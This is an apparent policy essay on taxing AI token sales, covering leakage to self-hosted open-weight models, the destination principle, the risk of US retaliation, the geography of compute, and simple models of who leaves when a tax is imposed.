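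Customers who run models themselves also have to maintain them. In a survey of 1,411 developers in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27 percent named computing costs as a challenge with open models, 26 percent named security, privacy or compliance, and 24 percent named maintenance. Only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough. Developers were 12 percentage points less likely to have open models in production than closed ones.

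Some companies will self-host because they don't want to give a provider their data. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) predicts that many Japanese firms will start with open-weight models on their own premises and never buy metered access. The paper is a scenario analysis, so it doesn't measure how many firms have done this. If it is right, the AI use that providers can count might grow slowly while total use grows fast, even if nobody is trying to avoid a tax.

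### What a customer gives up

Open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A company that switched to open models but wouldn't use a Chinese one would give up about six months of progress instead of three.

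How far open models lag depends on the date and the test. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released the model's weights in November, and the gap grew by a day each day after that. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to a public test, so the private results may be a better guide to what a customer would lose.

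Leaving can also save money, since Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Opus customers have already passed up that saving, so a 3 percent tax would probably lead few of them to switch, mainly those who were already close to doing so.

### How the proposals treat self-hosting

Mark Cuban would exempt open-source models and AI that people run on their own devices, according to Digital Today. The tax office wouldn't need any information about people who run models at home. But if the exemption covered open models that API providers host, the tax office would have to know which model answered each request, and some resellers mislabel their models. It would also have to decide whether a model is still open after a company has modified it privately, as Cursor did.

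Cuban's exemption would give customers a strong reason to switch to open models. At the top of his range, the charge would raise the average price of closed tokens from $0.70 to $1.20 per million, while open tokens would stay at $0.13. Closed tokens would then cost about nine times as much as open ones, up from about five times.

H.R. 10044 would instead tax companies that deploy an open-weight model and use it to reduce workforce costs, according to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). To collect the tax, the tax office would first have to discover that a company was running a model. It would then need to know how much the company used the model, what the tokens were worth and whether they had replaced paid work.

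It would be very hard to tell whether a self-hosted model had replaced workers. Suppose a company with 50 customer service workers installs a model and has 40 a year later. If its sales also fell, it might have cut those jobs anyway. Another company might keep all 50 workers but use the model to avoid hiring 20 more. In both cases, the employer would hold most of the evidence. A company that used AI only to build new products could also avoid the tax by self-hosting. If it used an API instead, the provider would owe tax on the sale whatever the company's purpose.

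Irwin and colleagues treat self-hosting as an unsolved problem. They suggest that researchers study an international registry of advanced AI chips and technology that could track chips or confirm how their owners use them. The government would learn from a registry who owned the chips, but not how many tokens the chips produced. Norway already makes data centre operators register and provide basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

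The registry would need a very low threshold to catch ordinary self-hosting. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that runs on one server scores ten points below the leading model on the comparison's index, and the best model that runs on a single chip scores 23 points below. An eight-chip H200 server has about 1 percent of the computing power at which the November 2026 chip rule starts to apply. Some people run smaller models on clusters of Mac minis, which a registry of data centre chips would miss.

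Much of this monitoring might raise no money under Irwin and colleagues' plan, which exempts business use and AI companies with low revenue. For example, a law firm that ran a model to draft its contracts would have no AI revenue. The government would have to monitor the firm's hardware but might find that the firm owed no tax.

### Taxing the sale where the customer is

A foreign provider is easier to tax than a self-hosted model because the customer still gets a bill. Under the destination principle, the country where the customer lives taxes the sale, wherever the seller or its servers are. If a customer in Greece bought $1,000 of tokens from an American company that ran the model in Ireland, Greece would tax the $1,000, and moving the servers to a country with lower taxes would not change that. Irwin and colleagues favour this approach partly because it would give revenue to countries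 that use AI but have no large AI companies.

VAT already works this way for many digital services. About 170 countries have a VAT, according to Bloomberg Government. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, quoted in the same article, would extend VAT to digital services that existing laws miss instead of creating an AI tax. The EU requires foreign companies to charge VAT on digital services they sell to its consumers, but lets them register in one member state for all their EU sales. Sellers generally need two matching pieces of evidence of a customer's location, such as a billing address and the country that issued the payment card.

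If a country's businesses bought AI in the same proportions as Menlo's American sample, the country could cover 95 percent of their API spending by registering just Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for tax. The remaining 5 percent might go to dozens of sellers, some with no local office or assets. The number of registered suppliers would therefore be a poor measure of how much tax the country was collecting.

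Under VAT, a French company that buys €1,000 of services from a foreign supplier usually declares the €200 of VAT itself and deducts the same €200, so it has little reason to hide the purchase. A token tax without a deduction would cost the company money if it declared the purchase, so a government would have more reason to collect the tax directly from the foreign provider.

The destination principle also partly answers Palmer Luckey's objection that Cuban's plan would tax American companies and make foreign models more attractive. If the law taxed every sale to an American customer, a Chinese provider would owe the same tax as OpenAI. But the United States would still have to make that provider pay. Developers can switch to a foreign provider with little technical work. Willison, for example, tried Kimi by pointing an ordinary programming tool at Moonshot's server.

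### The threat of American retaliation

Other countries would have the opposite problem, because most of the companies they taxed would be American. Several countries have digital services taxes, which usually apply to the revenue of large online companies. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that refused to withdraw these taxes. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax just before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

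A token tax would look less like a digital services tax if it applied equally to domestic and foreign sellers of every size, as VAT largely does. Irwin and colleagues want a revenue threshold to protect small domestic companies. But in a country with no large AI company of its own, that threshold could leave only foreign companies paying, and the United States might treat the token tax as another digital services tax.

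Irwin and colleagues propose that countries act together, and point out that the EU adopted its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. An AI tax would be harder to adopt because EU tax laws generally need every member state's agreement, so a single government that feared American tariffs could block it.

### Which countries can reach the machines

A country can tax a sale without having any servers, but it needs other powers to inspect a machine or switch it off. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins recorded where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered AI chips in October 2023. They counted cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centres that customers can choose between.

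| Country | Cloud regions with AI chips | With Nvidia's A100 (2020) | With Nvidia's H100 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| United States | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| Netherlands | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Brazil | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Philippines | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lehdonvirta and colleagues place 17 countries, including the United States and China, in the "Compute North", which has chips suited to training advanced models. Another 13 make up the "Compute South", whose older chips are better suited to running finished models. The rest form a "Compute Desert", with no AI chips in these companies' public clouds. Apart from exceptions such as India, every lower-income and lower-middle-income country is in this last group.

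The census is now three years old, and it left out private data centres, Google's own chips and the number of chips in each region. It also measures only where the machines are, but the companies that run them must obey their home country's laws as well. For example, a 2018 American law lets the police demand data from American companies wherever they store it. American companies receive about three quarters of the world's cloud spending, so the United States can put pressure on the operators of many machines abroad.

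The Philippines could require OpenAI to charge tax on sales to Filipino customers and could probably check the total against card payments. To stop a dangerous computing job in an Irish data centre, the Philippines would need help from the provider, Ireland or the United States. For a country in this position, collecting tax is much more realistic than enforcing safety rules.

### A simple model of leakage

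Suppose a customer leaves when the tax exceeds the cost of moving, including engineering work and worse answers, minus any savings. Let *t* be the tax rate, *m* the share of spending that could move at all, and *C* the highest moving cost among those customers, as a percentage of their bills. If their moving costs are spread evenly between zero and *C*, then, for tax rates up to *C*:

share that leaves = m × t ÷ C

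revenue = t × (1 − share that leaves)

At tax rates above *C*, the highest moving cost, every customer who can move does. The table starts with $100 of spending and assumes that 40 percent of it could move and that customers who leave pay no tax. Only *C* varies.

| Tax rate | Still visible if *C* is 20% | Revenue | Still visible if *C* is 5% | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | $0.98 | 92% | $0.92 |
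| 3% | 94% | $2.82 | 76% | $2.28 |
| 10% | 80% | $8.00 | 60% | $6.00 |

When users can move cheaply, raising the tax from 3 to 10 percent still more than doubles revenue, but it cuts the share of AI spending that providers can see from 76 to 60 percent. A finance ministry might accept that trade-off, though a safety agency probably wouldn't.

These inputs are assumptions, and the evidence on prices doesn't settle them. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. That suggests a small tax would change little, but the study compared different models and did not observe customers choosing between a taxed service and an untaxed one.

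How much spending can escape also depends on whether the law taxes open-weight models hosted by API providers. If it does, a customer who wants to avoid the tax has to self-host or find a provider that doesn't pay it. If it doesn't, the customer may only have to choose another model from the same gateway.

### Why the wrong customers may leave first

Large customers have the most to gain from leaving. If moving costs a fixed amount *F* each year, a customer with a yearly bill *B* saves money by leaving when:

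t × B > F, or B > F ÷ t

If *F* is $60,000, a 3 percent tax gives customers a reason to leave once they spend more than $2 million a year. At 10 percent, the threshold falls to $600,000. Because the biggest spenders have the most reason to leave, a government could lose a large part of the revenue from the tax, and information about some of the biggest AI operations, even if only a few customers left.

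Customers with something to hide have a different reason to leave, which is to avoid detection. Suppose 10 of providers' 1,000 customers are planning something dangerous. When the providers start checking identities and screening requests, 2 percent of the ordinary customers leave because of the inconvenience, and 8 of the 10 dangerous ones leave too. The providers keep about 97 percent of their customers but can see only 2 of the 10 that the government most wanted to find.

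If those eight left, they would have to use a model that was probably several months behind the best closed ones. A large operation would also need many chips, which are harder to buy or rent unnoticed than a few. Someone who needed only one server and could manage with an older model would lose much less by leaving.
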